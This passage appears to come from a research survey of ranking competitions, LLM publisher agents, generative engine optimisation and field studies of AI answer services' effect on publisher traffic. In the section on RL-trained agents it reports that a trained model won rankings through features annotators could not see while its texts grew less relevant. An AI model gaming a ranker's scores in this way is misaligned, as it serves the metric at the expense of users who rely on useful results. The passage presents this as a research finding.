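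Suppose publishers can set their emphasis on the query in steps of 0.1, and three of them start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The text at 0.5 ranks first, so the peak must be between 0.3 and 0.7. A text at 0.2 or lower cannot win while the text at 0.5 remains.

In the equilibrium that Raifer and colleagues construct, the winner stays where it is and the losers move to the nearest possible peaks, 0.3 and 0.7. If 0.5 wins again, the peak must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so the losers move to 0.4 and 0.6. If 0.6 then wins, the peak must be at 0.6, and the other two publishers move as close to it as they can.

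The losers take the smallest step because revision has a small cost. But a direct calculation for a single final round suggests that they should copy the winner more closely. If a text at 0.3 would beat the winner at 0.5, a text at 0.4 would beat it too, because a single-peaked ranker never scores a text below the texts on both sides of it. For the publisher at 0.2, the largest possible regret from either staying put or moving to 0.3 is a full win minus the cost of one step. Moving to 0.4 reduces this to a full win minus the cost of two steps.

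These differences are tiny compared with the value of winning, so the regret argument gives only a weak reason to prefer one text over another. The argument also depends on the ranker having a single peak, which LambdaMART doesn't have. A text that nobody has tried may do better, although the last winner is still a student's best evidence of what ranks well.

In a minmax regret equilibrium, each publisher's next move is reasonable given what it knows, but the texts can still change in every round, so the outcome may not be stable.

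### Picking the next winner

If losers win by becoming more like past winners, their revisions should help predict who wins next. Raifer and colleagues tested this on rounds in which the winner changed. For each query, a classifier picked the new winner from the previous round's losers. It used 15 measures, such as a text's similarity to the previous winning text and how many of that text's words the author had added. It had no direct information about the ranker.

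| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier (random forest) | 0.878 | 0.752 |
| Publisher with the most past wins | 0.685 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.627 | 0.242 |
| Every text labelled a loser | 0.753 | 0 |
| Every text labelled a winner | 0.247 | 0.396 |

Accuracy is the share of texts correctly labelled as winners or losers. Most queries had four candidates and one winner, so labelling every text a loser gives an accuracy of about 75%. F1 combines the share of predicted winners that won with the share of actual winners that the method found. For a method that picks one text per query, F1 equals the share of correct picks. The classifier therefore picked the winner about three times in four, compared with one in four for a random choice.

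This was easier than predicting what publishers will write, because the classifier was given the revised texts before picking a winner. It was also trained on other rounds with the same ranker, including later ones. Some of its success came from learning which features raised a text's rank in general, such as added query words, which helped whether or not the last winner contained them. But the three measures of overall similarity between texts were enough for an accuracy of 0.836, so similarity to the last winner does seem to matter.

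### One text for three queries

In Nachimovsky and Raiber's competitions, students tried to rank well for three queries expressing the same information need. The four versions of the competition used either LambdaMART or BERT as the ranker and either allowed or prohibited AI writing tools. The table shows how many of the three queries each winning text won.

| Ranker and tools | Won one query | Won two queries | Won all three |
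|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART, AI tools allowed | 17.9% | 17.0% | 65.1% |
| LambdaMART, no AI tools | 17.7% | 15.2% | 67.0% |
| BERT, AI tools allowed | 62.9% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| BERT, no AI tools | 65.7% | 27.6% | 6.7% |

Under LambdaMART, the three wordings worked almost like a single query. Under BERT, a text that won for one wording ranked between third and fourth on average for the wordings it lost. Whether publishers face one contest or several therefore depends on the ranker as well as on what users want. The AI tools made little difference to this.

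The average features of winning texts kept changing, unlike in the single-query competition. Nachimovsky and Raiber suggest that a student who ranked first for one query may have kept revising to win the other two. They see a parallel with their theory, in which competition for several queries may have no stable outcome.

But the competitions don't test that theory. Under the existence theorem, a game with five publishers and three queries has a stable outcome for any peak value, so there is no reason to expect endless revision here. Neither ranker had a single peak, and the students didn't know how the rankers worked. Unlike in the game, the reward depended on a text's median rank across the three queries, so a student who came first for two of them gained nothing more by winning the third. A test of the theory would need more queries than publishers and a ranker with a known peak.

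The students also revised less often than in the 2017 single-query competition. Only 847 of the 2,520 texts they submitted were distinct, or about 3.4 for each student and topic over ten rounds, compared with about 5.8 over eight rounds in 2017. The changes in the winners' features therefore do not show that students were constantly rewriting.

### Writing with AI tools

Students who could use AI tools wrote texts less similar to both the winning and the losing texts of the previous round. Their texts were still closer to the winning texts than to the losing ones, so the tools seem to have weakened herding without ending it. Similarity may have fallen because a model rewords what it receives, while a person can paste a sentence unchanged. The researchers measured similarity by shared words, so they may have missed some copying of ideas.

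Students also wrote slightly better texts when they could use AI tools. At least four of five annotators accepted 71% of these texts as valid, compared with 61% when students could not use the tools. Annotators marked 6% of texts as keyword stuffed when the tools were allowed and 9% when they were not. They agreed only moderately on quality, so the small difference in keyword stuffing is weak evidence of better writing.

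Bots using GPT-3.5 competed in every game without the students' knowledge. These bots wrote almost half of the texts that changed from round to round, but only 23.5% of the winning texts, while students wrote 67.9%. The rest of the winners came from bots that entered the original example unchanged in every round. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models, so these results are weak evidence of how people would do against AI writers now.

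The bots also make the results for people harder to interpret. Some bots had instructions to write with the winning texts in view, so when a student copied a winning text, it may have come from a bot that had copied another student.

### Steering what publishers write

If publishers copy whatever ranks first, a search engine can influence what they write. Goren and Tennenholtz used planted texts to make students' texts shorter or less relevant, and also tried to steer students towards a sub-topic. For the query "barbados", for example, they planted a text about the island's flag in one competition and one about tourism in another. Students' texts became much more similar to the planted text they had seen than to the one they had not.

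The researchers got a similar effect without planting by using a ranker that scored texts on their similarity to documents about the chosen sub-topic. This changed the students' wording more than planting did, but annotators judged that planting made the texts more clearly relevant to the sub-topic and less relevant to the original topic. A search engine could cause either effect by accident. For example, if its ranker favours short pages, publishers may copy the short pages at the top, making pages across the corpus shorter.

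In another test, the planted texts omitted the query words. The one for "barbados" used the name Bimshire instead. Students knew that search engines normally reward query words, but many removed them anyway. In the last round or two, they started putting the words back, probably because removing them had not improved their rankings. Publishers who copy a misleading text can therefore correct their mistake if the ranking below first place still reflects the real ranker.

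These experiments show that individuals copy a top-ranked text, but not how a larger herd would form. Only two students competed in each game. The other texts came from the 2017 competition or from the researchers, so their authors could not respond. Goren and Tennenholtz warn that a publisher could steer its rivals in the same way, by writing a text that ranks first on its own merits and has the features it wants them to copy. They did not test this, and it would be harder than planting a text, because a rival could improve on the publisher's text and take first place.

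### Ranking pages by their history

A ranker could also use a page's past revisions to judge whether its author is writing to rank higher. Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023), in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, tested this on texts from the earlier student competitions. They gave LambdaMART extra information about how each text's features had varied over past rounds and how similar the text was to its earlier versions.

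They measured the relevance of the top-ranked text on a scale from 0 to 1. With the extra information, the score rose from 0.800 to 0.860 on the 2017 data and from 0.772 to 0.864 on a set that combined texts from two competitions. Removing low-quality texts by hand helped much less, which suggests that spam filters miss many of the revisions that make texts less relevant.

BERT scored 0.664 on the 2017 data, compared with 0.766 for an older formula based on word counts. It did better in the first two rounds than later, so the students' revisions may have made its rankings worse. But Vasilisky and colleagues had too little data to train it further on these texts, and newer neural rankers might do better.

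Texts that had changed little tended to be more relevant. On the 2017 data, ranking texts only by their lowest similarity to any of their past versions, without using the query, gave a score of 0.822, higher than LambdaMART without the history. But most students had started with something close to the relevant example, so a text that had changed little was often still close to it. The pattern may not hold on the Web, where an unchanged page can be out of date.

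The test also had no students responding to the new ranker. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for ranking competitions, notes that data from human competitions are useful for analysing those competitions. Such data cannot show what the same people would have written under different rules. If publishers learned that the ranker preferred pages with a steady history, they might revise less, much as they would if each revision were penalised. They might also make their changes in many small steps, or start again with a new page.

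The competition data may still reflect some of what happens outside the classroom. Vasilisky and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found similar revision patterns in archived web pages, although many pages in that collection had no earlier versions to compare.

### Rewarding variety to reduce herding

Mordo and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, which is to make copying less rewarding. In half of the competitions, they used a ranker much like xMMR that gave equal weight to a text's relevance and to its difference from the texts ranked above it. The other half used relevance alone. Students didn't know that there were two rankers, and the researchers asked them not to use generative AI.

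In their theory, first place is worth 1 and second place less. Any text too similar to the winner ranks below all texts that are different enough. A publisher that cannot write the best-scoring text eventually stops competing for first place. It then either leaves its text unchanged or tries for second place, which requires a text that differs from the winner.

The competitions supported this prediction. With the bonus for variety, students copied winners less and the texts were more diverse. The table shows where the first-ranked text moved in the next round.

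| Next rank of the first-ranked text | Relevance only | Relevance and variety |
|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | 63% |
| Second | 26% | 11% |
| Third | 3% | 23% |
| Fourth | 3% | 2% |

When a winner lost first place, it usually fell to second under the relevance-only ranker, but with the bonus for variety it more often fell to third. Mordo and colleagues explain that if a close copy overtakes the winner, the ranker with the bonus penalises the old winner for resembling the copy. The bonus therefore discourages unsuccessful copying but can increase the harm a successful copy does to the original. A search engine could reduce this problem by checking which text appeared first.

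Variety did not measurably reduce the quality of the rankings. Both rankers scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on a standard measure of how well they ordered the texts. But each query had only four texts, most of them relevant, so almost any order would score well. A loss of quality for users would be easier to detect in a longer list with more irrelevant documents.

There was also no sign in the students' competitions that variety made the rankings less stable. Averaged over the four places, about 52% of texts kept their rank from one round to the next under each ranker. This does not contradict the lack of a stable outcome in some of Reinman and colleagues' games, because publishers in those games know the ranker. The students had to guess how it worked and had only seven rounds to learn.

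## Ranking competitions between language models, and tests of optimising for generated answers

Some researchers replace the students with language models and rerun a competition with one thing changed, so that they don't have to recruit new students for every test. Others have used models to generate answers from pages, to test whether rewriting a page makes the answers cite it more.

### Models as publishers

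The *CSP* simulator dates from February 2025, and Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) published a later version as *LEMSS*. In each game, four or five copies of one small model compete for one query over 30 rounds. The copies differ only in their assigned personas, such as a student, an English teacher or a professional editor. The models used are Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Ministral. All have fewer than ten billion parameters and are far weaker than current models.

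In every round, an agent receives the rules, the query, its current document and an instruction to stay close to its original text. It also gets some past rankings, but no scores and no description of the ranker. The "Listwise" prompt includes the full ranked lists from the last two rounds. The "Pairwise" prompt includes random pairs of documents from the last three rounds and shows which document in each pair ranked higher. The agent then submits a revised text. The ranker is E5, Contriever or Okapi BM25. E5 and Contriever compare embeddings of the query and the document, while Okapi BM25 is an older formula based on word counts.

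The simulator measures herding by comparing successive winning texts by different agents, and by comparing the top two texts in each round. It also counts distinct texts and measures how much each agent changes its own text between rounds. Crowd workers judged the quality and relevance of the top text in every second round.

### Do models herd more than people?

The one direct comparison sets two Llama competitions beside a seven-round competition between students, with the same ranker and four players per query. Texts grew more alike in all three, but the models' texts were more alike than the students'. The models and students differed less in outright copying. After seven rounds, four students had 3.8 distinct texts between them on average, and four models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. Gemma agents copied much more, and by the end only about half of the five agents' texts were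 distinct.

Some of this similarity probably comes from the set-up. No competition mixed different models, and copies of one model with the same prompt would write similar texts even without seeing each other's work. Nachimovsky and Raiber found that students who could use AI tools copied past winners somewhat less than students who could not, so machine-written text does not always mean more herding.

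Instructing players not to copy each other left more distinct texts, but annotators rated the winning texts lower on quality and relevance in most rounds. Changing the model affected the competition most, followed by changing the prompt, while changing the ranker made almost no difference. If many publishers relied on the same few models, those models might shape the corpus more than the ranker does. But all three rankers scored only relevance, so the result may not hold for a ranker that rewards variety.

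The best student in a game won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds, compared with 1.4 times for the best model. These figures are not directly comparable, because the students played shorter games, in which luck matters more. If every round were an independent lottery between four players, the luckiest would on average win about 1.8 times an equal share over the students' seven rounds and 1.4 times over the models' 30. The models' figure is therefore about what chance would produce, while the students' is well above it because some students were better than their rivals.

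On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three annotators accepted the models' winning texts as valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' texts. The models' texts were slightly less relevant.

Over 30 rounds, the agents changed their texts less and less. This is better evidence of convergence than the students' seven or eight rounds, but it doesn't show that the agents had reached a stable outcome, because the researchers didn't look for documents that would have done better. The games also had only one query, and in theory that is when publishers have the least reason to keep revising. No one has yet run model agents in a game with more queries than publishers.

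### Revising by prompt

The simulator's prompts come from Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o to edit a text of up to 150 words so that it would rank first, while keeping it very similar to the original. They tried 192 versions of the prompt with different information about past rankings. Pairwise and Listwise prompts worked best, and prompts that gave only past winners worked worst, apparently because the model learns less when it can't compare winners with losers.

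Bardas and colleagues first tested the prompts on finished student competitions. They replaced one student's next text with the model's revision and ranked it against what the other students had written. They then ran a live competition in which, for each of 15 queries, the model competed against two or three students and one or two unchanging texts.

The table gives two scores. Promotion is the number of places gained, divided by the largest possible move from that position. Faithfulness is roughly the share of sentences in the new text that the previous version supports, according to a separate language model.

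| Test and prompt | Model's promotion | Students' promotion | Model's faithfulness | Students' faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, LambdaMART ranker, Pairwise | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Finished, LambdaMART ranker, Listwise | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Finished, E5 ranker, Pairwise | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Finished, E5 ranker, Listwise | 0.34 | −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
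| Live, E5 ranker, Pairwise | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Live, E5 ranker, Listwise | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The model gained much less in the live competition. In the tests on finished competitions, the students could not respond to its texts, and the model never revised a text already ranked first, which could only have fallen. The live competition also used different queries, so the students' responses may explain only part of the difference.

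The model's live texts were relevant more often than the students' (80% against about 65%). The quality of the model's texts depended on the prompt. Annotators accepted 91% of the texts it wrote with the Listwise prompt, compared with 73% of the texts by students in the same games. With the Pairwise prompt, they accepted 82% of the model's texts and 93% of the students'.

Good results did not require a large language model. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, had already built a bot that improves a text's rank by replacing a short passage. In the test with the LambdaMART ranker, a version of the bot that replaces one sentence scored 0.31 for promotion, almost as high as GPT-4o, and 0.79 for faithfulness, well above GPT-4o.

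### Training an agent on rankings

Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained small models to win ranking competitions instead of only prompting them. Each training example contains a prompt, a text that ranked first and a text that ranked last. Training makes the model more likely to write the first text and less likely to write the second.

The researchers produced these examples in two ways. In the static method, a model writes five variants of one text and the ranker orders them. In the dynamic method, five copies of the model play a ranking game, and the examples come from the winning and losing texts. Each trained agent then played 30-round games against untrained agents on 50 new queries. The table shows the share of rounds each trained agent won with the Listwise prompt. An agent no better than its rivals would win 20%.

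| Model and training | Against other models | Against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral, dynamic | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma, dynamic | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen, dynamic | 33% | 49% |
| Llama, dynamic | 24% | 59% |

Dynamic training seems to teach the agent something about its opponents as well as the ranker. Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. Its advantage after training did not depend on having several rivals, since it also won over 70% of rounds against a single untrained copy. The advantage depended more on the ranker, as Mistral's win rate fell from 60% to between 27% and 29% under three rankers it had not trained on. When it trained on Contriever instead, it won between 44% and 58% of rounds under the other rankers.

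The trained agent's wins were a poor measure of how useful its texts were. In the first round, annotators gave its texts an average relevance of 2.73 out of 3, compared with 1.83 for an untrained agent. By round 30, against copies of itself, the trained agent's texts scored 2.23 and the untrained agent's 2.30. The trained agent still won 72% of games in that round, because it had learned to produce features that raise a text's ranking but that annotators could not see.

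This result also shows why texts that stop changing may not be a stable outcome. The untrained agents had largely settled by round 30, but they had failed to find documents that would have won more often.

Even after training, much of the Mistral agent's text was unfaithful to the original. In a one-round test on a student competition, 41% of it was faithful, compared with 35% without training and 79% for the students. Larger untrained models were much more faithful. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters reached 94% and rose slightly more places in the ranking than the trained Mistral agent.

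Mordo and colleagues also ran games with between one and five trained agents. With more trained agents, the texts in a game became more alike, while the ranker's scores for them stayed about the same. When all five agents have the same training, they can win only a fifth of the rounds each on average, so training no longer gives the group an advantage.

### Measuring visibility in an answer

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means revising a page so that generated answers cite it or use it more. *GEO* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and a measure of visibility that, according to Dekel and colleagues, has become common practice. The measure credits each page for the words in the sentences that cite it, splits the credit when a sentence cites several pages, and gives earlier sentences more weight. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version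 in which sentence i of N has weight e^(−i/(N−1)).

Suppose an answer has three sentences of 20 words each. The first cites page A, the second cites A and B, and the third cites B. The sentences have weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, and A and B split the credit for the second equally, so A gets 12.1 + 3.7 = 15.8 and B gets 3.7 + 4.5 = 8.2. A therefore has 66% of the visibility, although the two pages would have equal shares if all sentences had the same weight.

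*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the 2024 test. For each query, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and compared its answers before and after rewriting one of the results. Adding quotations raised a page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of about 41%. This is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". The increase applies to a page the model has already been given, and does not mean 40% more visitors or a better chance that a search finds the page.

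### Retests with newer models

Two later studies repeated some of the same rewrites on queries from the 2024 benchmark. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to write the answers, while Sourirajan and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3. The table shows how much each rewrite changed a page's share of visibility compared with leaving the page unchanged.

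| Rewrite | GPT-3.5 (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | gpt-oss-120b (2026) | Llama 3.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +19% | +10% | +12% |
| Add statistics | +31% | +2% | +15% | +11% |
| Improve fluency | +28% | +22% | +9% | +6% |
| Repeat keywords | −8% | −7% | +2% | +7% |

The gains from the first three rewrites were smaller in every retest, and even keyword stuffing helped slightly in 2026. Newer answering models may not fully explain these differences, because the studies also used different models to rewrite the pages, and Wu and colleagues took their candidate pages from another collection. Still, a publisher shouldn't expect a tip that worked on one model to work equally well on the next.

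Wu and colleagues got larger gains by learning what makes a page more visible in each model's answers. Their system, AutoGEO, finds the two candidate pages whose visibility in an answer differs most and uses a language model to explain the difference. It then merges thousands of explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering all the main aspects of a topic, and rewrites pages to follow them. With Gemini, this raised a page's share of the answer from 20% to 44% on research questions and from 18% to 34% on shopping questions. The rules for different answering models largely overlapped, but shopping and research questions shared only about a third of their rules.

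"Cooperatively" in the title means cooperating with the answering system, not with other publishers. The rewritten pages mostly left the quality of the answers unchanged or improved it slightly. One exception was Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers to research questions became less faithful to their sources, with the score falling from 97% to 85%. Other publishers lost visibility. If one of five pages gets 44% of the visibility, the other four average 14%, down from 20%.

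*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results. It tested nine kinds of rewriting on six types of content, including shopping, video games, news and debates, and measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after its rewrite. With GPT-4o mini, only three of the 54 combinations of method and content gave a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did.

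The best method, adding a summary for language models at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Individual movements were larger, but 61% of products kept their place, and the 13% that fell partly offset the 26% that rose.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2024 results mainly to the use of a different measure. An answer may use more of a page's words without citing it earlier. They also read the 2024 position-adjusted scores as support for their finding, but that is hard to reconcile with Martinez's figures, where those scores rise when pages add quotations, statistics or citations, or improve their fluency. The two measures seem to capture different things, and a shop that wants to be first in a list of recommendations should care more about citation order.

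### Getting in front of the model

All these tests start with a fixed set of candidate pages, usually five or ten. Puerto and colleagues measured how much a page's position in the text given to the model matters. Moving a retail product to the first position brought its citation forward by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. For news, where no rewrite helped, moving a page to the first position still brought its citation forward by 0.70 places. They conclude that GEO can complement ordinary search engine optimisation but not replace it.

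Martinez cites evidence that rewriting a page for citation can make it harder to retrieve, and found no technique with a lasting effect across several services on whether they retrieve a page. Tests that use fixed sets therefore probably make GEO look more useful than it is for a page that few searches return.

### When rivals rewrite too

If visibility is a share of a fixed total, the average gain must be zero when everyone optimises. With five pages, the average share is always 20%, whatever the pages contain. No experiment is needed to establish this, but experiments can show how quickly the gain shrinks, who loses, and whether a publisher should still optimise once its rivals have.

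Suppose five pages are equally visible in one answer, each with a 20% share, and a rewrite raises a page's share to 27% if no other page uses it. The rewritten page then has 1.48 times the weight of an untouched one. If every rewritten page has that same weight, the shares are as follows.

| Pages rewritten | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each untouched page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
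| 1 | 27% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 23% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 20% | – |

The publishers' shares are the same in the first and last rows, but the fifth publisher still gains by rewriting, because its share rises from 14.5% to 20%. If a rewrite costs less than that gain is worth, everyone will do it, and all five will end up with their original shares, less the cost of rewriting. This has the same form as the prisoner's dilemma.

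Puerto and colleagues tested the effect by letting between one and ten publishers use the same method on the same query. A publisher using the best method alone gained 0.36 places for retail products and 0.24 for video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more publishers adopted the method, and approached zero when all ten had. Their baseline is the citation order when nobody optimises, so this result matches the middle column of the table. It doesn't measure what a publisher would lose by not adopting the method when others do.

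An experiment by Sourirajan and colleagues comes closer to answering that. They rewrote from zero to all four of a page's rivals, using quotations, random combinations of methods or AutoGEO's rules, and then tested different ways of rewriting the page itself. With gpt-oss-120b, an unrewritten page's share fell from 20.03% to 17.99% when its rivals were rewritten. When all four rivals were rewritten, pages rewritten by a single method had a smaller share than an unrewritten page had when no pages were rewritten, so rewriting mainly limited losses.

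Their own system examines the rival pages, then chooses a combination from 15 kinds of rewrite. When no rivals optimised, it raised a page's share to 32.6%, compared with 27.2% for AutoGEO. As more rivals optimised, its advantage shrank more slowly than that of the other methods, but those rivals were using the older methods. If all five publishers used the new system, their average share would again be 20%.

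The visibility of individual pages can change greatly even when the total stays constant. In the 2024 tests, according to Martinez, adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115% and lowered that of the first-ranked source by 30%. Widespread optimisation could therefore help publishers that rank low in search at the expense of those at the top.

In both multi-publisher tests, the rivals rewrite their pages only once. Unlike the agents in the ranking simulator, who respond to each other every round, they never respond to each other's rewrites, so the tests cannot show whether publishers competing for citations would ever stop revising their pages. The attribution game allows for both outcomes, but no language model writes its answers.

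## What is observed in search engines and AI answer services in use

Unlike in the competitions, rankers on the Web change and nobody can see why a publisher edited a page, so field data cannot show whether publishers are choosing best responses. These data are more useful for measuring the value of a place in the results, how an AI answer changes that value, and whether publishers withdraw.

### What each rank is worth

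*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in the United States. Each installed a Chrome extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks. For one group, the extension also removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. The table covers searches for which Google put an overview at the top of the page.

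| Rank of result | Clicks per 100 searches, overview removed | Clicks per 100 searches, overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 23 | 12 |
| **2** | 9 | 4 |
| **3** | 5 | 2 |
| **All lower ranks** | about 8 | about 4 |

First place got about half of the clicks on ranked results, with or without an overview, and second place got about a fifth. First place is therefore the most valuable, as the models assume, but second place is also worth something, contrary to their assumption. Some of the gap in clicks probably reflects relevance, since Google tries to put the best page first. The experiment randomised the overviews but not the ranks, so it cannot separate the effect of rank from that of relevance.

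With only two publishers, a reward for second place doesn't affect which documents are stable. Suppose first place is worth 1 and second place 0.4, roughly the ratio in the table. Each publisher then gets 0.4 for every query, plus 0.6 for each query it wins. In the game with two publishers, four queries and p = 1/2, the even division earns each publisher 2.8. A publisher that instead puts 1% of the page on each of two queries and ties on a third earns 3.1. This gain of 0.3 is smaller than the gain of 0.5 without a second-place reward, so a smaller revision fee would prevent the change.

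This calculation assumes that the loser always comes second. On the Web, other publishers' pages would outrank a page with almost no content about the query, and with more than two publishers, the best document to publish can depend on the rewards for lower ranks.

### Clicks when an answer appears

Agarwal and Sen report in their revised results that an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. As expected, both groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, because the extension had no overview to remove. Removing an overview that appeared lower on the page also made no difference, although Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of query.

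Participants made about as many searches with overviews as without them, and were equally satisfied with the results. Links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. The first draft counted all searches, including those with no overview. In that draft, Agarwal and Sen found that people who saw overviews as usual made 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people who did not see them.

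Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence of how overviews affect users' clicks. But the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and publishers had no opportunity to respond by rewriting pages or ceasing to write. The experiment therefore measures only publishers' short-run losses.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked a result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to those pages. The difference in result clicks remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the query.

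This study was observational, and people who want a quick fact may be more likely to trigger an overview and less likely to click. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some participants may have seen different ones. About 18% of searches in their data produced an overview, compared with about 42% in the experiment early in 2026. If overviews keep spreading, publishers will lose more visits even if each overview has the same effect.

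ChatGPT sends users to outside websites less often than Google does. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, compared the two using browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. Part of the difference arises because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website, such as drafting a letter.

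Households also made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT. Between 20 and 30 weeks later, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. But households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, so other changes in their lives could explain some of the drop.

Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened web search in ChatGPT to people without an account. Existing ChatGPT users showed no detectable overall change in conventional searches compared with households that had used Google's Gemini, but those who had searched least before the change reduced their searches by 36%.

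Broader figures on lost visits are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an open website. It also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. That period begins two years before Google launched AI Overviews, so AI Overviews cannot explain all of the fall in traffic.

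In the basic ranking game, halving the value of every query leaves the stable outcomes unchanged, because the game assumes that writing and revising take no effort. When they do take effort, as in Wu and colleagues' model of AI overviews, fewer clicks give publishers less reason to write well. The measured losses in clicks therefore matter more for the quality of pages than for whether a stable outcome exists.

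### How many publishers share an answer

Generated answers usually cite several sources, but the number varies greatly. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports an average of 6.5 citations per question on Qwen, a Chinese service, and 52.2 on Grok. By contrast, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 82% of Grok's answers cited no website at all. These counts seem to depend heavily on the version of the service and how researchers query it.

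Google's overviews and ChatGPT's answers often don't cite high-ranking pages. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) found that, in a large sample of Google results pages with overviews, the overview cited a site ranked in the top ten 44% of the time.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that four services cite, reports that a small number of domains get a large share of the citations.

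| Service | Share of citations going to the 25 most-cited domains | Share of domains cited at most twice |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 30% | 83% |
| **Gemini** | 28% | 72% |
| **Perplexity** | 32% | 88% |
| **Copilot** | 16% | 87% |

*Don't Measure Once* (2026) measures the concentration of citations with the Gini index, which is 0 when all domains get equally many citations and approaches 1 when a single domain gets nearly all of them. In early 2026, the index ranged from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search. The index depends on which questions researchers ask and how many domains they count, so comparing values from different studies is risky.

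This concentration also exists in traditional search, so generated answers did not create it. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* finds that citations are spread slightly more evenly across domains in AI services than in traditional search results. Shi and colleagues found that visits from ChatGPT, taken together, were less concentrated than visits from Google.

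In the models, sites with a separate page for each subject have an advantage, which may be one reason for the concentration. But large sites also have more links and better reputations, and citation counts cannot separate the effects of these advantages. Some domains also include more than one publisher. Reddit, for example, hosts many authors who compete with one another.

Some AI answer services also cite their operators' own sites unusually often. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own domains, 13.7 times their share on other services. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's domains, 13.5 times their share elsewhere. These figures do not prove deliberate favouritism, because the operators may have better access to their own content. An operator can also be a publisher in practice, a role it does not have in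 the basic game.

ChatGPT's citations can vary when users repeat a question, even when it uses the same search query. In *Ask Again* (2026), almost two thirds of the pairs of answers that used the same query cited different sets of domains. The recommendations in these pairs overlapped nearly as much (0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1) as in pairs that cited the same domains (0.82). A publisher that loses a citation may therefore have lost it by chance, so the loss alone does not show that a rival wrote a better page.

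Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million search results in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search*. AI answers were less varied than traditional results in every category of information, and they cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. The study compared only what the services selected, so it does not show whether publishers had optimised the less credible pages.

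AI answers may affect variety differently within a single publisher's archive. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in late 2024 in which the Washington Post added AI answers, each citing up to five articles, to its site search for some of 37,561 readers. The study reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. The Post owned every article, so the experiment cannot show how competing publishers would share that attention.

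### Machine-written pages among the sources

*Synthetic Sources?* also checks whether the pages that AI services cite are AI-written. The audit classified every cited page it could retrieve as AI-generated on five of the nine domains with the most such pages. These five had between 26 and 62 cited pages each. Results for other domains were mixed: the audit classified 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages and 35 of 78 from the Times of India as AI-generated.

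These classifications are estimates, and some will be wrong. The audit classified about 4% of the cited pages from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, as AI-generated, which could reflect either researchers' use of AI or errors in detection. The counts show that sites whose cited pages appear to be entirely machine-written can be cited repeatedly. They don't show whether machine-written pages have an advantage, because that depends on how many such pages were available to cite.

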